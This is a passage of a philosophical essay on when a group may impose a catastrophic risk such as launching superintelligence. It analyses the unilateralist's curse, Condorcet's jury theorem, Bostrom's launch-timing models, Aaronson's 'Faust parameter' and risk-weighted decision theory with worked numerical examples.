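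If one laboratory can go ahead alone, the project stops only if all eleven judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.841<sup>11</sup>, or about 15%, so at least one laboratory goes ahead about 85% of the time. In general, if each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly favouring a project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The average estimate is still close to −1, but the highest of the eleven, which determines whether the project goes ahead, is typically about +0.6.

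Under majority rule, at least six of the eleven laboratories have to make the same mistake. The chance of this is about 0.4%.

Requiring unanimity is even safer against harmful projects, but it also blocks good ones. If the project's true value is +1, each laboratory wrongly opposes it about 16% of the time, so at least one vetoes it about 85% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he was not released.

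| Who must approve | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) is blocked | Either mistake, if all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory | 85% | 1 in 600 million | 16% |
| At least six of eleven | 0.4% | 0.4% | 16% |
| At least eight of eleven | 1 in 24,000 | 8% | 16% |
| All eleven | 1 in 600 million | 85% | 16% |

If each of 8 billion people had a veto and even a one in a billion chance of wrongly refusing, at least one refusal would be almost certain. One veto among 8 billion people is therefore very weak evidence against a project. The 3.2 billion votes against the 90/10 project are much stronger evidence, but the 4.8 billion votes in favour outweigh them if everyone judges equally well and independently.

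The best rule also depends on how bad each mistake is. If harmful and good projects are equally common, requiring eight votes instead of six is worthwhile when wrongly starting a project is more than about 22 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. This is plausibly true of projects that risk extinction.

People can also disagree because they want different things. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) compares organizations where everyone must approve a risk with those where one approval is enough. Requiring everyone's approval makes an organization give more weight to losses and less to gains than its members do, while requiring only one approval has the opposite effect. An organization may therefore be more cautious or more reckless than the people in it, even if none of them has made a mistake.

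### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures for majority rule depend on the laboratories' errors being independent. If all eleven instead copy their estimate from the same report, they will always agree, and they will all be wrong whenever the report is wrong, which is about 16% of the time. So the result will be the same whether the project needs one vote, six or eleven.

In most real cases, people's errors are partly shared and partly independent. In a large group, the independent parts cancel out, but the shared part does not. If the shared part accounted for half of the variance in each person's error, a majority of 8 billion people would still favour the harmful project about 8% of the time. With fully independent errors, the chance would be practically zero.

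The Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic result about the reliability of majorities in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is more than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time in a group of 1,001 and about 98% of the time in a group of 10,001. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority in the group of 10,001 is right about 2% of the time.

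The theorem gives absurdly high confidence in the majority when applied literally to the 90/10 ballot. If each voter had only a 50.000001% chance of being right, and the project was as likely to be good as bad beforehand, a 60% vote among 8 billion people would put the odds that the majority was right at more than 10<sup>27</sup> to one. The independence assumption is clearly at fault, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated".

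A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in the required sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to one another may still have read the same evidence, learned the same concepts or believed the same dishonest witness. Suppose a safety report has an 80% chance of being sound. Each voter who reads it has a 70% chance of judging the project correctly if the report is sound, but only a 30% chance if it is misleading. Each voter is right 62% of the time overall, which satisfies Condorcet's condition that voters are more often right than wrong. But when very many people vote, the majority will almost always be right if the report is sound and wrong if it is misleading, so adding more voters cannot raise the majority's chance of being right above 80%.

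Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more realistic theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. It requires only that shared evidence helps voters more often than it misleads them. On this view, a vote on the 90/10 project can be better evidence than its builders' opinion, but not much better than the information the voters received. The same limit applies to experts. If many reviewers agree that a particle collider is safe but all rely on the same calculation, their agreement may be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

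### What a poll of the uninformed shows

A poll may still contain some information if most of those who answer know nothing about the subject. If 100 people in a poll of 10,000 know the correct answer and the rest guess at random between two answers, the guesses mostly cancel out and the majority is right about 84% of the time. But people who know little rarely guess at random, and many of them may remember the same headline or film. If that shared influence gives each of the 9,900 a 51% chance of choosing the wrong answer, it outweighs the informed answers, and the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

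The pollsters may not be able to tell these two cases apart, because 10,000 answers look much the same in both. Polling more people makes things worse if the bias remains. A better test would be whether people who got their information from different sources and have something to lose from being wrong reach the same conclusion.

Jury theorems also require a question whose answer doesn't depend on the vote. The question of how likely the project is to kill everyone has such an answer. The question of whether a 10% risk is worth taking may not, although the theorems can apply to moral questions if those have correct answers. Voters may also be answering different questions. A dying man may vote yes because the project would be good for him, while his neighbour votes no because she thinks it would be bad for humanity. The encyclopedia entry describes theorems on which voters who judge only their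 own interests can still reach a decision in the common interest. But when each person has one equal vote, a small gain to one person counts for as much as a large loss to another, so a majority can vote for a project that benefits them but is harmful on the whole.

### Three remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act or veto alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

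The most obvious way to do this is to talk. If the eleven laboratories shared their information and averaged their estimates, the error in the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and a project worth −1 would look beneficial only about once in 2,000 times. But the people involved may not know about one another, or may still disagree after a long discussion. They may also be unable to share what they know safely, for example if scientists discover how to make HIV spread through the air. Discussion can also replace independent mistakes with a shared one if everyone follows a confident speaker who is wrong, although the encyclopedia entry holds that it usually improves people's judgement by giving them more evidence.

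Each laboratory could instead discount its estimate, as sensible bidders do at an auction. They bid less than they think an item is worth because they know that if they win, their estimate was probably too high. If each of the eleven laboratories went ahead only when its estimate exceeded 1.5, the harmful project would start about 7% of the time instead of 85%, and the good project would be blocked only about 2% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually calculate the right discount, which depends on how many others could act and how accurate they are.

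*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that fully rational actors would apply some discount without being told to. A laboratory's decision makes a difference only if no other laboratory goes ahead. If the others have all held back because they think the project harmful, this one has probably missed something and should hold back too. But if every laboratory reasons this way, they will all hold back whatever they think of the project. Their restraint then shows nothing about their opinions, and each may as well trust its own judgement. One stable solution is for each laboratory to act on a favourable opinion only some of the time. With fifteen laboratories that are each right 75% of the time, and a project as likely to be good as bad, each would act on a favourable opinion about 15% of the time.

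This helps, but on those figures a harmful project would still go ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own opinion and less than 2% under a majority vote. Rational actors who can communicate should therefore vote.

The remaining remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the laboratory with the tallest director could start the project, the chance of a mistake would fall from 85% to 16%, because one laboratory is less likely to err than at least one of eleven that can each act alone. They prefer following existing laws or holding a vote among those who could act. Where a vote is impossible, an actor can try to predict how it would have gone. National laws are not enough for global projects, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

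A vote among those who could act can be badly misleading. Suppose that 69 companies considered the project, and that only those with a favourable estimate built a laboratory. If the project's true value is −1, about eleven will have built one. Those eleven will vote for the project unanimously, although the other 58 judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this problem and consider extending the vote to people who could have acted, or to everyone affected. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that outsiders may lack important information, and that giving it to them may be dangerous.

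### Dissenters who were right

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept him silent. David Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He thinks acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas, and that a principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress.

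Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not have been better off if earlier generations had followed their principle. They suggest that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget those who failed. In the earlier paper, they also suggest that the successes may have been luck. Centuries of unpopular inventions may have amounted to one large bet on science, and winning a bet doesn't show that it was sensible. This is possible but hard to test, and a critic could explain away almost any historical record in the same way.

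A better reply is that acting alone is less dangerous when a mistake does little damage. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily, and other people could have discovered the mistake. Under those conditions, lone actors can do a lot of good even if most of them are mistaken, because a few large successes outweigh many small failures. But no later success could make up for a failure that killed everyone.

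Whistle-blowers may also improve a vote. If the builders privately estimated the risk of extinction at 30% while telling the public it was 10%, an employee who revealed this would give 8 billion people better evidence. One reader of Hornbein's post suggested thinking for ourselves but acting together. That advice fits the mathematics, since people who feel obliged to agree with the group can't correct its mistakes.

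### Groups that are too cautious

The curse may be useful in groups that reject too many good projects. If each of the eleven laboratories underrated every project by 1 on average, and any one of them could start a project alone, the good project would almost always go ahead and the harmful one would go ahead only about 22% of the time. A majority vote would block the good project half the time.

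*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount without thinking about it. Existing institutions may also deal with the problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug but sees signs of possible side effects. She should normally send it on for further testing, because later trials exist to catch such dangers and stopping it at her stage would achieve little.

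Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, especially with new technologies and small chances of enormous disasters. His example is research that altered influenza viruses. The scientists defended it with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. These methods may work for ordinary laboratory accidents, but they weren't designed for the risk of a global epidemic. A gamble with extinction is an even clearer exception. If the voters are too cautious, the builders can try to persuade them with better evidence or a smaller experiment before anyone takes the full risk.

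### Actors who profit

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants to promote the common good, but the people who could start a project often have the most to gain from it. Suppose each of the eleven laboratories would receive a private benefit worth 2 units and counts it in the project's favour. Each would then approve the harmful project about 84% of the time, and a majority would approve it 99.6% of the time. Majority rule gives no protection because the laboratories are all biased in the same direction.

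*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a more extreme conflict of interest, in which a government that is 99% sure it will lose a war might rationally accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid defeat. If several such governments endorsed the gamble, their agreement would show very little about whether it was good for humanity, because it would reflect how much they feared losing.

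People's approval or refusal is much better evidence when it goes against their interests. In the example with private benefits, a laboratory is more than 100 times as likely to reject the harmful project as the good one, so even one refusal is a serious warning. Approval shows almost nothing, because a laboratory that stands to benefit nearly always approves the good project and usually approves the harmful one too. Some opponents may also be rivals who would lose money if the project succeeded, and their opposition is weaker evidence for the same reason.

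Some groups shouldn't find it easier to agree. In the earlier paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses who run a cartel that any of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if each boss acts on his own opinion. Similarly, laboratories that agreed to start a dangerous project together might be harder for everyone else to stop.

### Why good evidence is not permission

In the best case for the 90/10 project, well-informed voters who used different sources and had no special interest in the result would still approve it by 60% to 40%. That would be good evidence that the project was wise. But a sufficiently reliable calculation could provide the same evidence without a vote, and it would not amount to anyone's consent. The encyclopedia entry notes that jury theorems concern only whether decisions are correct, not people's rights to participate or the legitimacy of the result.

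Such evidence can still support part of an argument that the project is permissible. McCarthy's test is whether the reasons for a risk are good enough, so a reliable vote could help the builders meet it. But Steigleder's objection would stand even if everyone were certain that the project was good on the whole.

Bostrom and colleagues compare their case for deferring to a group with Joseph Raz's account of authority. According to Raz, a person should normally accept an authority if she would act on her own reasons more successfully by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. This gives builders who want to serve the common good a strong reason to obey a no vote, since the voters are likely to make fewer mistakes than the most optimistic builder. It gives the contented woman, who has nothing to gain from the project, a weaker reason to accept a yes vote. The vote may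 be a better guide than her own opinion to what is good for humanity, but even if it is right about that, she may also be right about what is good for her.

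## How much risk people would have reason to accept

It may be right for the contented woman to vote against the 90/10 project and for the dying man to vote for it. Each can ask what odds are good enough, leaving aside who may impose a gamble on whom. The simplest way to decide is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

### Double or nothing

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asks Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether a follower of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham should apply this method to the welfare of everyone. Bankman-Fried says he feels very strongly that they should. Cowen then asks whether he would play, and keep on playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

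Bankman-Fried has two reservations. The two Earths must not interact, since humanity might have settled the second one anyway, and he wonders how a player could know that the offer was real. With those settled, he accepts the game, and he still accepts it when Cowen supposes that he keeps playing. When Cowen suggests that he would gamble himself into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replies that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

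On average, each round multiplies the number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | about a million | 1.49 |

The average keeps rising because a tiny chance of an enormous success outweighs the near certainty of losing everything. A player who compares plans by their averages will always find it better to plan one more round, so there is no best place to stop. But a player who never stops is certain to end with nothing, so always accepting the bet is the worst policy available, even though each bet looks favourable.

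Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in federal prison for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). His crimes don't refute his reasoning about the bet, so people who refuse the bet need a better argument than his character.

There are two arguments against accepting a 49% chance of destroying the Earth for a 51% chance of creating a second one. The first is that the bet is favourable only if the second Earth adds at least 96% as much value as the first, and many people would think that losing the only Earth is far worse than failing to gain a spare. The other is that the second Earth's inhabitants would be new people, so on a person-affecting view, the 8 billion people who take the risk would be accepting a 49% chance of death for no benefit.

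### Forty years or 1,400

A gamble is easier to defend if the people who might die are also the ones who would benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers such a gamble, launching an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He expects that it would cure diseases and reverse ageing if the launch went well. He compares the launch to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will die before long without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else is on course to die eventually.

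His first model compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. After a success, everyone would have the death rate that healthy people in their early twenties have in rich countries today, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

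(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

At a 10% risk, success would only have to raise the average from 40 years to 44.4. The high threshold depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as much as next year, an assumption Bostrom later relaxes in two ways.

One is to discount the future. At 3% a year, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year someone has to wait for it, apart from the chance that she won't live to see it. The 40 years are then worth about 18 present years, and the 1,400 only about 33.

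Another approach is to give each additional year of life less value than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it at once, even with a small bonus for playing. Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to the number of years raised to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from studies in health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, rather than the 35 times it would be worth if every year counted equally.

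| Assumptions about success | Highest risk that is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% |
| 1,400 years, each worth less than the last | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, with both adjustments | 35% |
| 60 years of life, with neither adjustment | 33% |

Discounting therefore affects the threshold far more than the mild curve he uses. A more pronounced curve would also matter. If value rose only with the number of years to the power of 0.1, the threshold without discounting would be about 30%. Still, a 10% risk is below the threshold in every row of the table. If the choice really were between this gamble and nothing, most people who cared only about the length of their own lives would have reason to accept it.

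### Waiting for better odds

People can usually delay a risky choice, as when a patient puts off an operation in the hope of a safer technique. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year, while people go on dying.

If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth every year, the first year of delay reduces it by one percentage point. But in the model everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so about 2.5% of people die during that year and miss the benefits. On those figures, people lose more from the delay than they gain.

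In general, let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a success, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk (for a fall of *g* a year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)). People maximize their life expectancy by waiting until the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

With *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, the results are as follows.

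| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 5 weeks | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 19 months | 3.9 years |

People should wait longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch and slow research isn't worth waiting for. The unsettling result is that they should accept the greatest danger when research does least to reduce it. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at once even with just a 50% chance of survival.

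Discounting at 3% adds 0.03 to the formula's denominator, which lowers the acceptable risk in the third row from 19% to 15%. But discounting can also raise the acceptable risk if life after a success would be much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

The constant death rate overstates the harm of delay, at least over a few years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population each year. The model uses 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die several decades from now. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk in the third row from 19% to about 6%. A project with a 10% risk would then be worth postponing for several years, even for people who care only about their own life expectancy.

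Bostrom also doubts that progress would be steady. Researchers would probably learn most once they had a finished system to examine, so he favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before putting it to full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to let the date depend on the results, going ahead sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This helps only if those in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

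If people voted on the 90/10 project at today's odds, they would be settling in advance a question that they would do better to leave open.

### Who has reason to hurry

No single launch date suits everyone. A sick man with five years to live has a yearly death rate of about 20%. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, then by the formula he has reason to go ahead as soon as the risk is below 65%, since he will probably die before it falls much further. A healthy woman of twenty in a rich country already has the low death rate that the 1,400-year figure assumes, so a year's delay barely reduces her life expectancy. She has good reason to wait while the risk is still falling, unless she expects the new life to be far better than her present one.

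Quality of life matters for the same reason. Someone who is poor or in constant pain loses less if the gamble fails and gains more if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier date than the comfortable and secure. Many moral philosophers also give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. That extra weight would make the best date for the world as a whole earlier.

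Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left in which to wait, on average, than people in rich ones. Their populations are younger, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. He also considers the idea that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy, so that dying at eighty is no great misfortune. On that view the young would deserve more weight, because they have the most to lose, and the best date would be considerably later. He suspects that people find the idea plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a success would remove.

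The argument from poverty is weaker than the one from illness. It assumes that the benefits of success would reach the poor, and Bostrom's paper sets aside questions about who would profit most. In addition, many poor people die of diseases that doctors can already treat. They have as much reason to want existing medicine now as to want an earlier gamble on new medicine, and existing medicine carries no risk of killing their children.

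### Objections to the timing argument

Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves the loss of future generations for later work. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date and a badly designed pause might do harm, for example by moving research into secret military programmes.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the first restriction infuriating. He calls it a kind of deniability clause that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations from one point of view. The complaint is a little unfair, because philosophers ordinarily work out what a single moral view implies. But the abstract of Bostrom's paper states without the restriction that superintelligence is like surgery and not like Russian roulette, and a reader in government may well remember the comparison and forget the restriction.

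The restriction greatly affects how much risk people would have reason to accept. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In the simple model, people who care only about themselves launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to give later generations a better chance of existing, they could wait nearly 22 years, by which time the risk would be half that, at 16%.

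Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the model maximizes. He guesses that if the average person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, she would not even say 1% and would find the question mad. If that is her considered preference, it is paternalistic to override it because a calculation shows that she would gain. Bostrom notes that an old woman may want AI to be launched later for her grandchildren's sake. He thinks such feelings roughly cancel out, since the young also want their parents to live, but that reasoning doesn't cover a desire for humanity to continue.

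Häggström's most serious complaint is that the paper never mentions consent, which he would seek from a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports his complaint, because the calculation can give a patient a reason to agree to an operation, but a surgeon may not operate without her consent, however much she would gain.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk in his formula to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader of the paper applied this to an act that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is two more than people have now. By that measure, this act is as good as a 97% risk of killing everyone, and both are better than doing nothing.

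A defender of the model can reply that it shows only when life expectancy rises, and that nobody claimed such a rise was enough to justify an act. She can add that the massacre divides people into victims and beneficiaries, whereas the gamble gives everyone the same fate. The first reply is correct, but it concedes the main point, that a rise in life expectancy does not justify the gamble by itself. The second faces the problem with equality that Keeney found, because the gamble is more equal only in that it might kill everyone. The 3% who survived the massacre could at least have descendants. If the massacre is monstrous, an increase in average life expectancy cannot be what makes the gamble permissible.

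### Riches and years

A gamble that offered only wealth would be much less attractive. Bostrom describes a model from the economist Charles Jones's paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which a utilitarian planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should use the AI depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

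A small calculation of the same type illustrates this. Suppose the technology raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and a year of life at today's standard is worth six times what a person consumes in it. The planner weighs the chance of survival against how well the survivors live. She should stop using the technology once another year's growth adds less than 1% to the value of the survivors' lives.

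| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds as much as the last | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The planner has the same technology and faces the same danger in every row. She accepts a one in three chance of extinction in the first row and a one in fifty chance in the last. Reasonable people could hold any of these attitudes to money, and economists don't agree on which is most accurate.

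According to Bostrom's summary, Jones's planner will tolerate much more total risk if the technology also reduces mortality. A millionaire may have little use for a second million, but she probably wants a second healthy decade nearly as much as the first. The best argument for the 90/10 project is therefore that it would cure diseases, and the wealth it promises adds little to the case.

### The Faust parameter

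People could also name the largest risk they would accept without using the models. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number his "Faust parameter". He defines it as the probability of existential catastrophe that he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says that his might be as high as 2%.

Some readers took the figure as his estimate of the danger from AI, but it was about how much risk would be acceptable. When pressed for an estimate, he gave a probability of about 2% that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity. The estimated and acceptable risks can differ, since someone could think the danger was 30% and accept no more than 1%.

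A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, which is a very large number to accept in exchange for answers to questions, even important ones. Häggström reports that Aaronson has given a better reason, that AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Aaronson puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2% even without AI, from nuclear war, climate change or something else.

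How much risk this justifies depends on the size of those other dangers. Suppose they amount to 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century, and a success would remove them. A planner who cared only about whether humanity survived would wait until a further year of safety research reduced the risk by no more than the danger of waiting. If research cut the risk by a tenth each year, she would go ahead when the risk had fallen to about 1%. If the other dangers came to 1% a year, she would accept about 9%. Bostrom's simple model gives 19% at the same rate of progress, almost entirely because it counts ordinary deaths from disease and old age, which don't threaten the species.

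A Faust parameter is the highest risk that one particular person would accept. Faust staked his own soul, and Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2% risk gives his neighbour no reason to accept it. If everyone had such a number, a majority vote would let a project go ahead whenever its risk was below the median, while a unanimity rule would require the risk to be below the lowest number. If 60% of voters approve the 90/10 project, the other 3.2 billion people learn only that they are more cautious than the average voter or have less to gain.

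The parameter is also easy to misuse when decisions are repeated. As Häggström points out, a company that accepts a 2% risk for one AI model will presumably accept it for the next, and its competitors will do the same. The chance of surviving *n* such releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases under 2%, each would need a risk below about 1 in 1,700.

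This sum assumes that the risks are independent. If the 2% reflected doubt about a single fact, such as whether systems of this kind are dangerous at all, then surviving the first release would show that the later ones were safe too, and the total risk would stay at 2%. The real total probably lies between these two cases, but closer to the first when each system is more powerful than the last, because the safety of a weak system is little evidence that a strong one is safe. An accepted level of risk is therefore better treated as a limit on all the builders' releases combined than as a limit on each release. Voters asked to approve one release would need to know how many others were planned.

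### Whose caution should count

Two people can agree on all the probabilities and on how good each outcome would be, and still disagree about whether to gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that both may be rational. On her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person may give the good outcomes less weight than their probability because they might not happen. If a gamble has a bad outcome worth *w* and a good one worth *b*, and the good one has probability *p*, its value to her is

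*w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*),

where *r* is her risk function. Somebody who simply maximizes expected value has *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, so that a 90% chance counts for only 81%.

This is separate from the falling value of extra years or money. A woman might value her thousandth year as highly as her first and still be unwilling to risk the first to get the thousandth.

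If life now is worth 10 and death 0, as before, and a good outcome is worth 12, the 90/10 project has an expected value of 10.8, so someone who goes by expected value alone should vote yes. The cautious person, who squares the probability, values the project at 0.81 × 12, or 9.7, and should vote no. But this much caution rules out few gambles when the prize is enormous. It lowers the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's first model from 97% to 83%, and cubing the probability, which is even more cautious, lowers it to 69%.

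Buchak proposes the rule of deferring to other people's attitudes to risk, or being cautious when nobody knows them. The rule is attractive because a guardian's own love of gambling doesn't justify betting a child's savings. But it's unclear how to apply the rule to the 90/10 project once a vote has shown that people's attitudes differ. The project exposes everyone to the same risk, so the builders can't follow each person's attitude separately.

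They could add up what the project is worth to each person, given that person's own attitude to risk. Suppose 60% of people maximize expected value and the other 40% cube the probability of the good outcome. If the good outcome is worth 12, each member of the majority gains 0.8 and each member of the minority loses 1.25. On average, the project is then slightly worse than doing nothing, although it wins the vote. Following the majority's attitude is therefore a different policy from respecting everyone's. A third policy, following the most cautious person's attitude, would amount to giving that person a veto.

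In his paper on respect for others' risk attitudes, Mogensen examines a further choice in any such calculation. A planner can first work out how much each person's prospects are worth to that person and then combine the results. Alternatively, the planner can first add up everyone's well-being in each possible outcome and then apply a cautious risk function to the totals.

The order in which we combine people and risks matters for the pollutant that gives each person an independent one in ten chance of death. Suppose everyone weights survival by the square of its probability, and survivors have lives worth 12. Each person's prospects with the pollutant are then worth 9.7, and everyone would refuse it. But a planner who adds people up first is almost certain that 90% of them will survive. She has hardly any uncertainty left to be cautious about, so she puts average well-being at 10.8 and approves.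 Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes favours starting with each person, and it is hard to see how approving a risk that everyone rejects could respect them.

That method also has awkward results. Mogensen shows that it is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that the goodness of outcomes determines what people should do. Suppose a single dose of medicine is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and both Ann and Ben square their probabilities. Giving it to Ann is worth 10. If a coin toss decides who gets it, each has a half chance but counts it as a quarter, so the toss is worth only 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Yet both possible results of the toss are as good as giving the medicine to Ann, so a consequentialist must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving it to her. Most people would think the toss fairer.

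The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that the rule of caution pushes consequentialists towards preferring early human extinction. A long future might be wonderful, but it might also contain suffering on a vast scale. If the good future has a value of 100 and a probability of 70%, and the terrible one a value of −100 and a probability of 30%, the expected value of survival is 40, which is better than extinction at 0. But a planner who squares the probability of the good future values survival at −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, and so prefers extinction.

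Few people will accept this conclusion. They may doubt that the terrible future is nearly that likely or that bad. They may also deny that we owe it to others to adopt their attitude to risk in every choice. Someone can respect a patient's caution about her own operation without having to weigh all public dangers as the most nervous citizens do.

Mogensen objects that some of the people whose attitudes are supposed to count will be born only if humanity survives. They have no level of well-being in the outcome where it doesn't, so a planner who starts with each person's prospects has no value to enter for them in that outcome. Mogensen finds no known way of combining people's interests that both gives acceptable results when the population can vary and respects attitudes to risk when it is fixed. Adding up everyone's well-being within each outcome first avoids this problem, but the planner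 can then no longer claim to respect any particular person's attitude to risk.

So respect for other people's caution is a poor reason to welcome extinction on behalf of future people, but a better reason to hesitate over the 90/10 project. This is because the project endangers people who are already alive, many of them would refuse the odds, and the builders can ask them to find out how many.

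## Experiments and surveys

Experiments can show how people behave when they choose risks for others or lose a vote, and surveys can show how many people say they want a dangerous technology, but neither can show what is permissible. If nearly everyone were willing to gamble with a stranger's life, a rights theorist would still say that doing so is wrong. But some moral arguments depend on facts about people. Following Buchak's rule of deferring to other people's attitudes to risk requires finding out what those attitudes are, and if the builders of the 90/10 project claim public support, a survey can be used to check that claim.

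### Choosing risks for other people

Psychologists have studied choices made on other people's behalf for about fifty years. In a typical experiment, some participants choose between a safe and a risky option for themselves, others make the same choice for somebody else who has no say in it, and the researchers compare the two groups.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Overall, people took practically the same amount of risk when choosing for others as when choosing for themselves. The difference was 0.009 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.11, where a positive number means more risk for others.

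This average combines opposite effects from different kinds of decisions. In decisions about relationships, such as whether to ask somebody out, the difference was 0.55, so the average choice for someone else was riskier than about 71% of the choices people made for themselves. In medical decisions it was −0.27, so the average choice for someone else was more cautious than about 60% of people's own. Choices about money showed no overall difference, although people took less risk for others when every possible result was a loss.

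In *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), Polman and Wu reviewed studies of whether people take more or less risk when choosing for others than for themselves. Some earlier studies had found bolder choices for others, some more careful ones, and some no difference. Polman and Wu found that the average difference was very small at most, but that people accepted less risk for others in medicine.

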